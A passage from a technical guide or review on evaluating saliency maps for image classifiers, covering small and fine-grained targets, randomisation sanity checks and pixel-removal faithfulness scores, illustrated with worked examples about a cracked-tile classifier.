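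A removal test for contrastive maps therefore has to track both classes. Elisha and colleagues remove the marked pixels in steps and measure how the gap between the two probabilities changes. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, integrated gradients scored 13.5, Grad-CAM 22.6 and Iterated Integrated Attributions 25.1. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which some of the same researchers developed, combines attributions from several layers. Elisha and colleagues also conclude that groups are easier to explain than single classes, because scores for groups were higher. That evidence is weaker, because each kind of question has its own formula and the scores aren't on a common scale.

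In bird photographs, too, ordinary saliency maps may only slightly favour the details that distinguish species. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, trained vision transformers to recognise 200 species and compared the saliency near labelled parts, such as the beak and wings, with the saliency on the rest of the bird. The ratio averaged between 1.10 and 1.22, depending on the training and the saliency method, where 1 would mean that the map covered the bird evenly. Between 56% and 69% of the total saliency fell on the background.

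The networks may use the whole bird and its surroundings, but the saliency maps could hardly isolate a beak even if the networks relied on one. The maps have one value for each 16 × 16 patch, and one of the two saliency methods, attention rollout, gives the same map for every class.

A related problem is that a map often looks much the same whether the network names the right species or the wrong one. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) address this in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*. They take a misclassified photograph and find the position in the last convolutional layer that contributes most to the prediction. They replace its features with similar ones from a correctly classified photograph, and repeat this until the network gives the right answer. The replaced positions show which changes were enough to correct the mistake, which is more informative than a single map. However, each position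 is still a cell of the last layer, so a replacement may change both the beak and the feathers around it.

### Small targets in medical images

Medical studies provide much of the evidence about small targets, because specialists can outline a disease on a scan and compare the outline with a saliency map. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), by Saporta, Gui and colleagues, tested seven saliency methods on ten conditions, using several network architectures, and compared the results with how well radiologists located the same conditions. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for conditions that were small or had complex shapes. Grad-CAM also located a condition better when the network was more confident.

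Coarse cells in the map would produce this pattern, but so would a network that recognised small abnormalities from something else in the X-ray. Comparing the map with radiologists' outlines measures its plausibility, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the map is unreliable for a doctor who wants to know where the abnormality is.

An earlier study by Arun and colleagues examined pneumonia and pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that often appears on an X-ray as a thin strip of air. According to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, they applied eight saliency methods to several networks and concluded that the use of saliency maps in medical imaging needs more scrutiny.

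One alternative is to build the network so that each region's contribution is known. *MedicalPatchNet* classifies patches of a chest X-ray separately and combines the results. Its AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network on the same ten conditions. (AUROC is a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.) The contributions are exact, but the patch size still limits how small a detail they can locate.

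A study of skin lesions reports much better results. Channa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *PEFT-MedSAM*, trained a U-Net to outline lesions and computed Grad-CAM maps from its decoder. In 510 of 519 photographs (98.3%), the map's brightest point fell inside the lesion. In most of the other nine, the lesion was very small relative to the photograph.

The maps could reach this success rate and still often miss small lesions. If 20 of the 519 lesions were very small and accounted for eight of the nine misses, the success rate would be 60% for those and 99.8% for the rest. The study doesn't report rates by size, or how often a fixed point in the middle of the photograph would have hit the lesion. The task also favours the maps, since a map from a U-Net's decoder may largely copy the predicted outline.

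Channa and colleagues argue that the misses reflect the test, not a real failure, because the U-Net still outlined those lesions satisfactorily although its saliency was faint and spread out. The U-Net may well have worked correctly, but the saliency map did not show how it outlined these lesions.

The maps also don't explain the study's best model, a transformer called PEFT-MedSAM. It scored 0.94 and the U-Net 0.87, where 1 means a perfect match with the specialists' outlines. When Channa and colleagues tried the same test on PEFT-MedSAM, the brightest point landed in the lesion much less often, so they evaluated the U-Net's maps instead.

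### Thin structures

A long wire or crack can still be hard to map because it is narrow. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, tested saliency methods on three segmentation networks. They hid the brightest 20% of pixels inside an object and measured how much the network's average probability for that object fell.

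The best method in this test divides the photograph into a 14 × 14 grid and hides one cell at a time. On PASCAL VOC, hiding the pixels it marked lowered the probability by 52%, compared with 29% for a method that multiplies activations by gradients, as HiResCAM does. The grid method's maps were less stable. The correlation between its maps of the original and slightly altered photographs was 0.82, compared with 0.98 for the gradient method. Sakib and colleagues also combined the two methods and got results in between.

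Their examples of failures include maps that only partly covered thin structures and weak boundaries. They don't count how often this happened, but they identify the fixed grid as one cause. In a 224 × 224 photograph, each cell is 16 × 16 pixels. A wire two pixels wide that crosses a cell fills 32 of its 256 pixels, so hiding the cell removes seven times as much background as wire.

Averaging over the object is probably another cause, just as averaging over a whole picture can hide a crack tip. If a thin leg makes up 1% of a chair's pixels, losing the leg completely lowers the chair's average probability by at most 0.01, so the leg is almost blank on the map. Averaging over only the leg's pixels would fix this, but a finer grid alone would not.

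### Choosing a map for the size of the detail

No map can show a detail that is lost when the image is resized. Shrinking a photograph from 2,240 pixels across to 224 reduces a crack five pixels wide to half a pixel, which blends it with the glaze. If the crack is no longer visible in the resized photograph, the network may be relying on something else.

A reasonable rule of thumb is that at least two cells should fit across the detail. For a 224 × 224 input, this gives:

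| Width of detail | Grid | Map to start with | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels or more | 7 × 7 | Grad-CAM, or HiResCAM if a single fully connected layer with separate weights for each position follows | A blob that covers neighbouring features |
| 32 to 63 pixels | 14 × 14 | Hidden-layer map that keeps a gradient for each position | Features that the two classes share |
| 8 to 31 pixels | 28 × 28 or 56 × 56 | The same, from an earlier layer | Edges that the network detects but doesn't use |
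| Under 8 pixels | Every pixel | Integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, with and without filtering | Noise, or a filter that removes the detail |

The 10 × 10 detail therefore needs a 56 × 56 map. A narrow crack belongs in the last row even if it runs across the whole tile, because its width determines the row.

The cut-off for filtering a pixel-level map should be high enough to keep one cycle for every two widths of the detail. In an image 224 pixels wide, a detail four pixels wide needs 224/8 = 28 cycles per image, so a cut-off of 10 would blur it badly. A mark that appears only in the unfiltered map could be noise or a real detail. Recomputing the map after adding a little random noise to the photograph helps to tell them apart, because a real detail should stay in place.

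Whether to use a contrastive map depends on the question, not on the size of the detail. If the question is why the network chose "cracked" over "chipped", the difference between the two logits is the better target at any resolution. On a coarse grid, a contrastive map can pick out the cell that separates the classes but can't show which feature in that cell was responsible.

If the original photograph has enough resolution, cropping closer to the detail may help more than changing the saliency method. Enlarging a crop fourfold makes a 10-pixel detail 40 pixels wide, so it spans more than one cell even on a 7 × 7 grid. But the network may respond differently to the crop, so the logits for the crop need checking against those for the full photograph.

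When two details share a cell, the most direct way to separate their effects is to edit the photograph. For a tile with a crack beside a scratch, this means painting over one at a time to match the surrounding glaze. If the difference between the "cracked" and "chipped" logits falls from 5 to 1 when the crack is covered, but only to 4.8 when the scratch is covered, the network relies mainly on the crack.

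## Running randomisation tests

A saliency map that shows what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it learned. Looking at the map is not enough to tell whether it would. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, outlines a crack in a tile without using a network, and the result can look much like a saliency map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer et al., 2018) therefore compared the maps of trained networks with those of networks that had learned nothing useful.

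### Randomising weights and labels

They used three procedures:

- Cascading randomisation replaces the weights of the top layer with random numbers and computes the map again for the same image and class. It then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until the whole network is random.
- Independent randomisation replaces the weights of one layer at a time and leaves all the other layers trained.
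- Label randomisation shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them until its training accuracy exceeds 95%. The network can only reach this by memorising, so its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing.

If the maps look the same after training on shuffled labels, they can't explain how images relate to labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, where a map that stayed the same couldn't explain how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

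They randomised the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps. Each step covered a whole block, including all its parallel branches and its batch normalisation. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They ran the label test only on these smaller networks.

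Four measures compared the maps from before and after randomisation. Two were rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels from weakest to strongest, one using signed attributions and the other their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches. The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) measure correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps.

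### Which methods passed

| Method | After randomising weights | After training on shuffled labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected | Pass |
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Depends on the measure |
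| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still covers most of the digit | Fail |

Guided Grad-CAM also failed, as expected, because it multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation. In a separate example, a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays produced a guided backpropagation map almost indistinguishable from the one it produced with random weights.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the table suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed as high as guided backpropagation's, so anyone judging by SSIM alone would have failed both methods.

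Adebayo and colleagues used a very simple network to explain why an untrained one can still produce a sensible map. It applies a single 3 × 3 filter with weights w at every position, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them up. Away from the border, the gradient for a pixel is

∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ · wₖₗ

where k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. On plain glaze, the nine units around a pixel are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same everywhere. Along a crack, some are active and others are not, so the gradient differs there. The map therefore outlines the crack even if the weights are random.

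### Signs and black pixels

The mixed results for integrated gradients led to the first dispute. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had reported that random and trained networks produced similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in a note that attributed the similarity of the integrated gradients maps to two choices in the analysis.

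One choice was to include pixels whose attributions could not change. With a black baseline, every network gives a black pixel an attribution of zero, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. These pixels tie for the lowest rank in both maps, which pushes the rank correlation of the absolute values towards 1. Even if only half the pixels are zero in both maps, two otherwise random maps have a rank correlation above 0.8.

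The other choice was to take absolute values. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0 as they randomised the network. In their signed maps, parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative.

When they took absolute values but left out the black pixels, the correlation levelled off at about 0.4. Integrated gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so two maps of the same image always share that factor. To measure the similarity this causes, they multiplied the same image by two unrelated random maps, and the results had an average correlation of 0.424. A correlation of 0.4 can therefore occur even when nothing from training remains in the map.

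The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues includes the signed correlation, which also fell to about zero for integrated gradients. The two sides therefore agree on the numbers but differ over what a person would notice, because many maps use only brightness and hide the sign. Sundararajan and Taly accept that careful visualisation needs more work. It is sensible to show signs in the picture and keep them in the test, since a test of signed attributions is weak evidence about a picture without signs.

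In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed integrated gradients on Inception with and without the final multiplication by the image, the factor shared by the original and randomised maps. Without it, the maps looked random from the third step of the cascade, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half as high. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing both versions to see how much of a map's structure comes from the image.

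In their text experiments, by contrast, both versions changed almost completely once the weights were random. The network was BERT, a language model that they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A word enters the network as a long list of numbers, and integrated gradients adds up their attributions to give one score per word. Positive and negative attributions largely cancel, which removes the pattern that survives in images, so the change doesn't mean that the method is more faithful for text.

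Randomisation can also make integrated gradients harder to compute accurately. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the numerical error rose sharply on the randomised Inception network, probably because the network's output had become less smooth, though some of the increase may reflect larger outputs. Completeness is therefore worth checking before counting a changed map as a pass.

### When the data make the maps alike

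A map can stay the same after randomisation because of the photographs rather than the method. If every photograph shows one object on a plain background, a random network responds mostly to that object, and a trained network may correctly use it too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that this confounds the original tests, since an MNIST image contains only a digit and many ImageNet photographs have one centred object.

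They designed tasks in which the trained network should look at only part of the image:

| Task | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| Tell whether the bottom half of a digit is missing | Part of the digit |
| Name the shape added to a picture of a digit | The shape |
| Name the digit in the same picture | The digit |
| Classify one of two ImageNet photographs placed side by side | The photograph from a fixed group of five classes |

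In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, guided backpropagation passed the randomisation tests on these tasks. For a picture of an espresso beside another object, a random ResNet-18 produced positive saliency on both, while the network trained on the pairs produced it only on the espresso. They conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

That conclusion goes a little too far. Their examples show that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but someone who uses it on ordinary centred photographs still can't tell a trained network from a random one. They are right that a failure doesn't rule out the method for every task. Results can also differ between networks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the tests to networks that locate objects and reports that explanations for one of them, EfficientDet-D0,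 passed.

Narrow datasets are especially prone to this confounding. *FedXCrop* (2026) ran a cascading test on a crop disease classifier, using 40 photographs from four apple classes. The table gives the rank correlation with the original map.

| Randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Last feature block as well | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Next four blocks as well | 0.29 | 0.32 |
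| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad marked diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM, but the study warns against relying on that result because SmoothGrad partly failed this test. Its maps hardly depended on the top of the network, where the classes separate. The remaining correlation of about 0.2 is hard to interpret because it could come from the shape and position of the leaf. Comparing the maps of two different random networks would show how much of it does.

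### Why noise gets the best score

If a low similarity after randomisation is good, random noise is ideal. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved this for SSIM. For a patch of two maps A and B, it contains the product

[(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is the average of a patch, σ² its variance and σ_AB the covariance of the two patches. C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the covariance can't be negative, the expected score is lowest when it is zero, and unrelated noise achieves that. Binder and colleagues proved the same for rank correlation and for a normalised squared difference.

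Adding even some noise to a method's maps can improve its result on this test. Suppose a map has a variance of 1 before and after randomisation, and the two versions have a covariance of 0.6. If their averages are equal and the constants negligible, the product is 2 · 0.6/(1 + 1) = 0.6. Adding independent noise with a variance of 2 to both maps leaves the covariance unchanged but raises each variance to 3, so the product falls to 1.2/6 = 0.2. The noisy method looks more sensitive to the weights, although its maps contain no more information about them.

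This may explain part of the plain gradient's success, because gradients in deep networks resemble noise. Binder and colleagues also blurred the marked regions and measured the effect on the output, and in this test guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat the plain gradient. They acknowledge that blurring creates unnatural photographs, so the result doesn't establish which maps are better, but it shows that the two kinds of test measure different things.

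Making the classes compete for each pixel can also lower similarity scores. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) does this, and its maps change much more after randomisation than those of input times gradient. But in a random network, chance largely decides which class wins a pixel, so the competition could break up the image's outline after randomisation without making the original map any more faithful.

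### What survives at a skip connection

Randomising part of a branching network may leave most of its computation intact. Suppose a residual block has weights θ, and the layers above it are approximately linear for small changes to the image. The logit then splits into two parts:

f(x; θ) ≈ A(x; θ) + B(x)

A is what reaches the output through the block, and B is what bypasses it on the skip connection. If a saliency method M explains a sum by adding the maps of its parts, then

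M(f) ≈ M(A) + M(B)

Replacing θ with random weights θ′ changes only the first part, A. M(B) is the same in both maps, so they differ by M(A′) − M(A). A faithful map must therefore still include M(B) after randomisation.

For example, the tile classifier's logit for "cracked" might have these contributions:

| Path | Crack | Rim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip connection | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Trained block | 1 | 1 | 2 |
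| Randomised block | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Whole network before | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Whole network after | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The map hardly changes because the crack remains about twice as important as the rim. A method whose map changed completely would score better despite giving a worse explanation. Comparing only the block's contributions reveals the effect of randomisation, because they change from 1 and 1 to −1 and 0.5.

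Binder and colleagues observed this in ResNet-34. When they randomised one layer at a time, all 1,000 logits for three ImageNet photographs remained strongly correlated with their original values. After randomising the second convolution in the last residual block, they used LRP to separate the contributions of the block's two paths. The skip connection's contribution stayed practically the same. The convolutional path's contribution changed a great deal but was weaker, so the complete map barely changed. An unchanged map can therefore be correct, although three photographs are too few to establish how often this happens.

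This argument applies to independent randomisation. In a cascade, the layers above the merge are random too, so the skip connection's contribution also changes. Part of the map can survive even in a network without skip connections, because if the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no classifier built on them can use it, whether its weights are trained or random. When Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, features such as a lake's surface, skin and grass stayed faint in the LRP maps.

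Strong activations also tend to remain important. Suppose a unit receives two equally large groups of activations, and every activation in the first group is ten times as large as any in the second. With random weights centred on zero, the probability that the weaker group matches or exceeds a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most

½ − arctan(10)/π ≈ 3%

The parts of a photograph that produce strong activations below the randomised layers are therefore likely to stay bright.

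A skip connection from input to output can preserve an even simpler pattern after randomisation. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to explain a weather network's temperature forecast for one location. That location's temperature six hours earlier dominated the map. This is physically sensible, but a network that predicts only the change and adds it to the latest measurements would tend to produce a similar map even with random weights.

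### Smoother maps, entropy and the order of layers

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two revisions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages the maps of many noisy copies of the photograph, as SmoothGrad does, before and after randomisation. It then compares the averages, which contain less gradient noise. Hedström and colleagues recommend 50 copies.

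Smoothing made the maps of gradient-based methods more similar to the originals, but hardly affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore accounted for some of the gap between methods, but most of it remained. The smoothed test also scores an average map that the user may never see.

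Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's attributions into 100 bins by value and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram:

ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The score is the relative rise in entropy after randomising the whole network:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

If 90% of a map's pixels fall in one bin and 10% in another, its entropy is 0.33. If randomisation makes the split equal, the entropy rises to 0.69, and the score is about 1.1. The score needs only two maps per photograph and avoids SSIM's bias towards noise. But a histogram doesn't record position, so if randomisation moved all the saliency from the crack to the rim without changing its values, the score would still be zero.

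Hedström and colleagues included random maps as a control. These ranked lower under the entropy test than under the original test, as they should, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or LRP ranked even lower. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient under the entropy test, reversing their order in the original test.

They also scored the reliability of the tests themselves by checking whether results stayed steady under slight disturbances and responded to severe ones. In each of 16 settings, one of the revised tests scored higher than the original, but sometimes by only 0.001. All the scores were between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

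The order of randomisation also affects how much the maps change. When Hedström and colleagues randomised a single layer, at either the top or the bottom of the network, accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance. The maps changed faster when randomisation started at the bottom, because this destroyed early features that would otherwise have passed through the rest of the network. Guided backpropagation maps, which seemed almost unaffected by randomisation from the top down, changed noticeably when it started at the bottom. Every method they tested passed if any change counted as a pass, but this is a much less demanding criterion than the one Adebayo and colleagues used.

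Randomising single layers gives the least predictable results. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested maps that explain why a network rates two images as similar, here a bee and a fly. When layers were randomised cumulatively from either end of the network, the rank correlation was 0.30 or below. When only one layer was randomised, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.92. A value of 0.92 might mean that the map does not depend on that layer, or that the layer contributes little to the result.

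### Measures that disagree

Recent studies have found large disagreements between similarity measures. *Hidden Monotonicity* tested SplitLRP, a version of LRP, by randomising the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16. Between the maps from before and after randomisation, the rank correlation was about 1.00 and the HOG similarity about 0.99, but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. The ranking of the pixels had hardly changed, so a pass based only on the low SSIM would be misleading.

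Cosine similarity, which treats each map as a list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists, can instead overstate how similar the maps are. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the maps built into a small vision transformer had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals after full randomisation. But the rank correlation between patches was negative, and the brightest 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, which is about chance level.

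Smooth, positive maps easily produce a high cosine similarity even when randomisation changes the ranking of the patches. For example, if three patches have attributions of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 before randomisation and 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1 afterwards, the cosine similarity is 0.99, although the strongest and weakest patches have swapped places.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes that attributions take through the network, not just the final maps. It treats the backward pass as a probability distribution over paths and measures the Hellinger distance between two such distributions:

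H = √(1 − Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ))

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of path i in the two networks. Suppose a pixel gets half its attribution through each of two branches in the trained network, and 90% through one branch in the random network. The pixel's total could be the same in both, but the distance between the routes is 0.32. The paper reports that this distance separated trained from random networks even when their maps looked alike.

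Randomisation tests help show where a branching network's attribution comes from, but they don't make the map itself more informative. If two networks produce the same map by different routes, someone who sees only the map still can't tell the networks apart.

### A protocol for a branching network trained on narrow data

The original tests are still useful, but only for checking whether the map depends on what the network learned. Sarpong and Commey call them necessary but not sufficient, and Binder and colleagues recommend using them only to detect an effect, not to compare methods that show one.

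A randomisation test should randomise every branch that enters a merge at the same time. A skip connection that passes its input on unchanged has no weights, so the test should randomise the layers that feed it instead.

| Architecture | What to randomise together |
|---|---|
| Inception | All the filters in the block |
| ResNet | The residual branch and every layer below the merge |
| U-Net | The decoder, the bottleneck and the encoder, whose feature maps the links copy |
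| Siamese network | The shared layers, so that both images still pass through the same weights |

The simplest version randomises the whole network, including batch normalisation, and repeats this with several random seeds. The maps should explain the same class before and after randomisation, since the network's prediction will probably change. The comparison should keep the signs of the attributions and leave out pixels that get zero from every network because they match the baseline. Dividing each map by the square root of its average squared attribution puts the maps on the same scale. Dividing by the maximum instead would let one extreme pixel determine the scale.

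Then record how far the logits moved. ImageNet has 1,000 logits per photograph to correlate, but the tile classifier has only three, so it is better to correlate the "cracked" logit across 50 or more photographs. The result determines how to interpret the maps:

| Logits | Maps | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Change | Pass, if the controls behave as expected |
| Change | Stay the same | Fail |
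| Stay the same | Stay the same | No verdict; randomise more of the network |
| Stay the same | Change | Probably noise, or a fault in the method |

Two controls show what a meaningless result looks like. One is a map of fresh random noise, and the other is the output of an edge detector. It also helps to measure how much each map changes when the trained network stays the same and the photograph gets a little noise. Invented but realistic correlations might look like this:

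| Map | Trained network, slightly noisy photograph | Randomised network, original photograph | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.00 | 0.00 | Fail |
| Edge detector | 0.95 | 1.00 | Fail |
| Method being tested | 0.90 | 0.35 | Pass |

A method passes only if its map is stable for the trained network and clearly different for the random one. The noise map fails the first condition and the edge detector fails the second. The required margin between the columns needs to be set before the test, or almost any change could count as a pass. A plain gradient map may fail because it is too noisy, even though it depends on the weights. In that case, running the same test on a smoothed version shows whether any stable part of the map depends on training.

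Comparing the maps of two independently randomised networks gives a baseline for the 0.35. If those maps also correlate at 0.35, the photograph and architecture can account for all the remaining similarity. A second method that scored 0.10 would not necessarily be better, because its maps might be noisier. Both methods pass the test, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

With narrow data, a saliency method may fail the randomisation test because of the photographs, so a second task is worthwhile. Following Yona and Greenfeld, someone could place photographs of a glazed and an unglazed tile side by side in random order and train the network to classify only the glazed tile. If the trained network's map still covers both tiles equally, as a random network's might, the object's position can't explain the failure. This tests the method on that architecture, but it doesn't test the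 original classifier.

Label randomisation takes little compute on a small dataset, but it has two complications. If the network starts from ImageNet weights and only its last layers are retrained, the true-label and shuffled-label versions share most of their features, so their maps may agree. Training both versions from scratch avoids this. Shuffling can also give near-identical photographs different labels, which forces the network to memorise specks of dust or small differences in lighting. The maps should then move away from the cracks, and a method that still outlines them is probably reproducing the edges in the photograph rather than showing what the network uses.

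## Scoring a map by removing pixels

Two saliency maps can both pass a randomisation test and still mark different pixels. The usual way to choose between them is a removal test, which replaces the pixels that a map marks as important and measures how the network's output changes. The result depends on the map, but also on what replaces the pixels and how the network reacts to a damaged photograph.

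### Deletion and insertion

The two most widely used scores come from *RISE* (2018), which introduced the masking method of the same name. The deletion score takes four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top pixel, or a small group of top pixels, with a fill value such as black.
3. Record the probability that the network now gives to the class.
4. Repeat until none of the original pixels remain, and compute the area under the curve of probabilities.

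A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion score uses the same ranking but starts from a blank or blurred image and puts the original pixels back, so a large area is good.

In a simplified example, a network classifies a five-pixel photograph as "cracked" with a probability of 0.90. Pixels a, b, c, d and e contribute 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0 to that probability. From most to least important, map A ranks the pixels a, b, c, d, e, and map B ranks them c, a, e, b, d.

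| Pixels deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |

The area is the sum of the six probabilities, with the first and last halved, divided by five. Map A scores better on deletion and also on insertion, where its area is 0.64 against 0.50. In this example the insertion area is always 0.90 minus the deletion area, because each pixel contributes the same amount regardless of the others. In a real network pixels interact, so the two scores can favour different maps.

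### Images unlike the training data

A photograph with many pixels blacked out is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the probability may fall for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the photographs, and most of the original network's loss of accuracy came from their unfamiliar appearance.

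Different maps leave holes of different shapes, so the effect of the holes on the network doesn't cancel out when two maps are compared on the same test. Some maps may also pick out pixels whose removal disrupts the network without removing much evidence. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), removing the pixels chosen by integrated gradients made the output fall much faster at first than removing those chosen by occlusion or LRP, but the output then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that mislead a network.

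Narrow training data make the problem worse because they leave the network's response to a damaged photograph, which is what the removal test measures, almost entirely to chance. The three tile classifiers that gave identical scores under an unchanging lamp had weights of −1, 0 and 5 for an empty corner with a darkness of 3. Painting that corner white changes their scores by +3, 0 and −15. Training photographs taken under different lamps would have ruled out at least two of these classifiers.

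This can go badly wrong on a small medical dataset. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a transformer on 792 breast MRI samples to distinguish between no lesion, a benign lesion and a malignant one. They deleted patches in 5% steps, using different fills. Their "black" and "white" fills were far outside the range of intensities in the test scans. Attention masking, which works only for transformers, excludes a patch from the network's calculations instead of painting over it. The table gives some of the deletion scores (lower is better).

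| Map | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black fill, no method did clearly better than a random map. All the scores were close to one third, which is the average probability of a class when a three-class network's output doesn't depend on its input. The black patches had therefore probably disrupted the network within a few steps. With attention masking, the best methods beat the random map by 0.176.

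Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the order of the top two methods changes with the fill. This is weaker evidence, because their confidence intervals overlap in every column. The study covers one network, which was right only 57% of the time. It doesn't include a larger or more varied dataset for comparison, so it can't show how much of the problem came from the data.

### The fill value can decide the ranking

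For a dark crack in a light tile, black is the worst possible fill. It leaves the crack as it was and turns the glaze beside it into something that looks like a crack. Other fills have faults of their own:

| Fill | What happens to the crack | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Black | It stays | Nearby glaze may look cracked |
| Average colour | It disappears | The edges of the patch may look like new cracks |
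| Blur | It fades, if it is narrow | A broad shadow hardly changes, so it seems unimportant |
| Inpainting by an image generator | It probably disappears | The generator may restore other evidence |

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 fills. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the fill, so someone could choose a fill to favour a particular method.

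They proved that this happens even in a linear model. Let the score be S = 2x₁ + 5x₂, with pixels x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 8 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so the best map ranks x₁ first, as input times gradient does. Adding noise of 0.5 shifts the score by 1 if it is added to x₁ and by 2.5 if it is added to x₂, so the best map ranks x₂ first, as the plain gradient does. Both maps are correct, because each predicts the effect of a different change to the image.

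Picard and colleagues want a fill that removes information and keeps the image close to the training data, and they found that existing fills did one at the expense of the other. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) gives the example of painting each segment of a photograph in its average colour, which looks natural but hides less than using one colour for every segment. The difference grows as the segments get smaller. A segment that lies entirely within a crack would stay dark.

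Inpainting fails when the network relies on the background. If a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, a good map marks the snow, and a generator filling the gap will probably paint more snow. The husky probability then stays high, so the map scores badly even though it is correct. On a narrow dataset the generator has even fewer alternatives. If every cracked tile lay on a grey bench, it would fill a missing patch of background with more grey bench.

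Picard and colleagues propose making a separate fill for each network. They optimise an image until the network's second-to-last-layer activations are close to zero, so that it contains no evidence for any class. This gave a better compromise than the standard fills. However, this is a form of activation maximisation run in reverse, and it may not find the best image. An image that is neutral as a whole also may not stay neutral when only a few of its pixels appear in the middle of a tile.

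### How far the scores agree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, treated removal scores like psychological tests and asked whether they gave consistent results. They used a network that classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with 86% accuracy, four saliency methods and an edge detector. Their main score is the average fall in probability over the first L deletions:

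AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ [f(x) − f(xₖ)]

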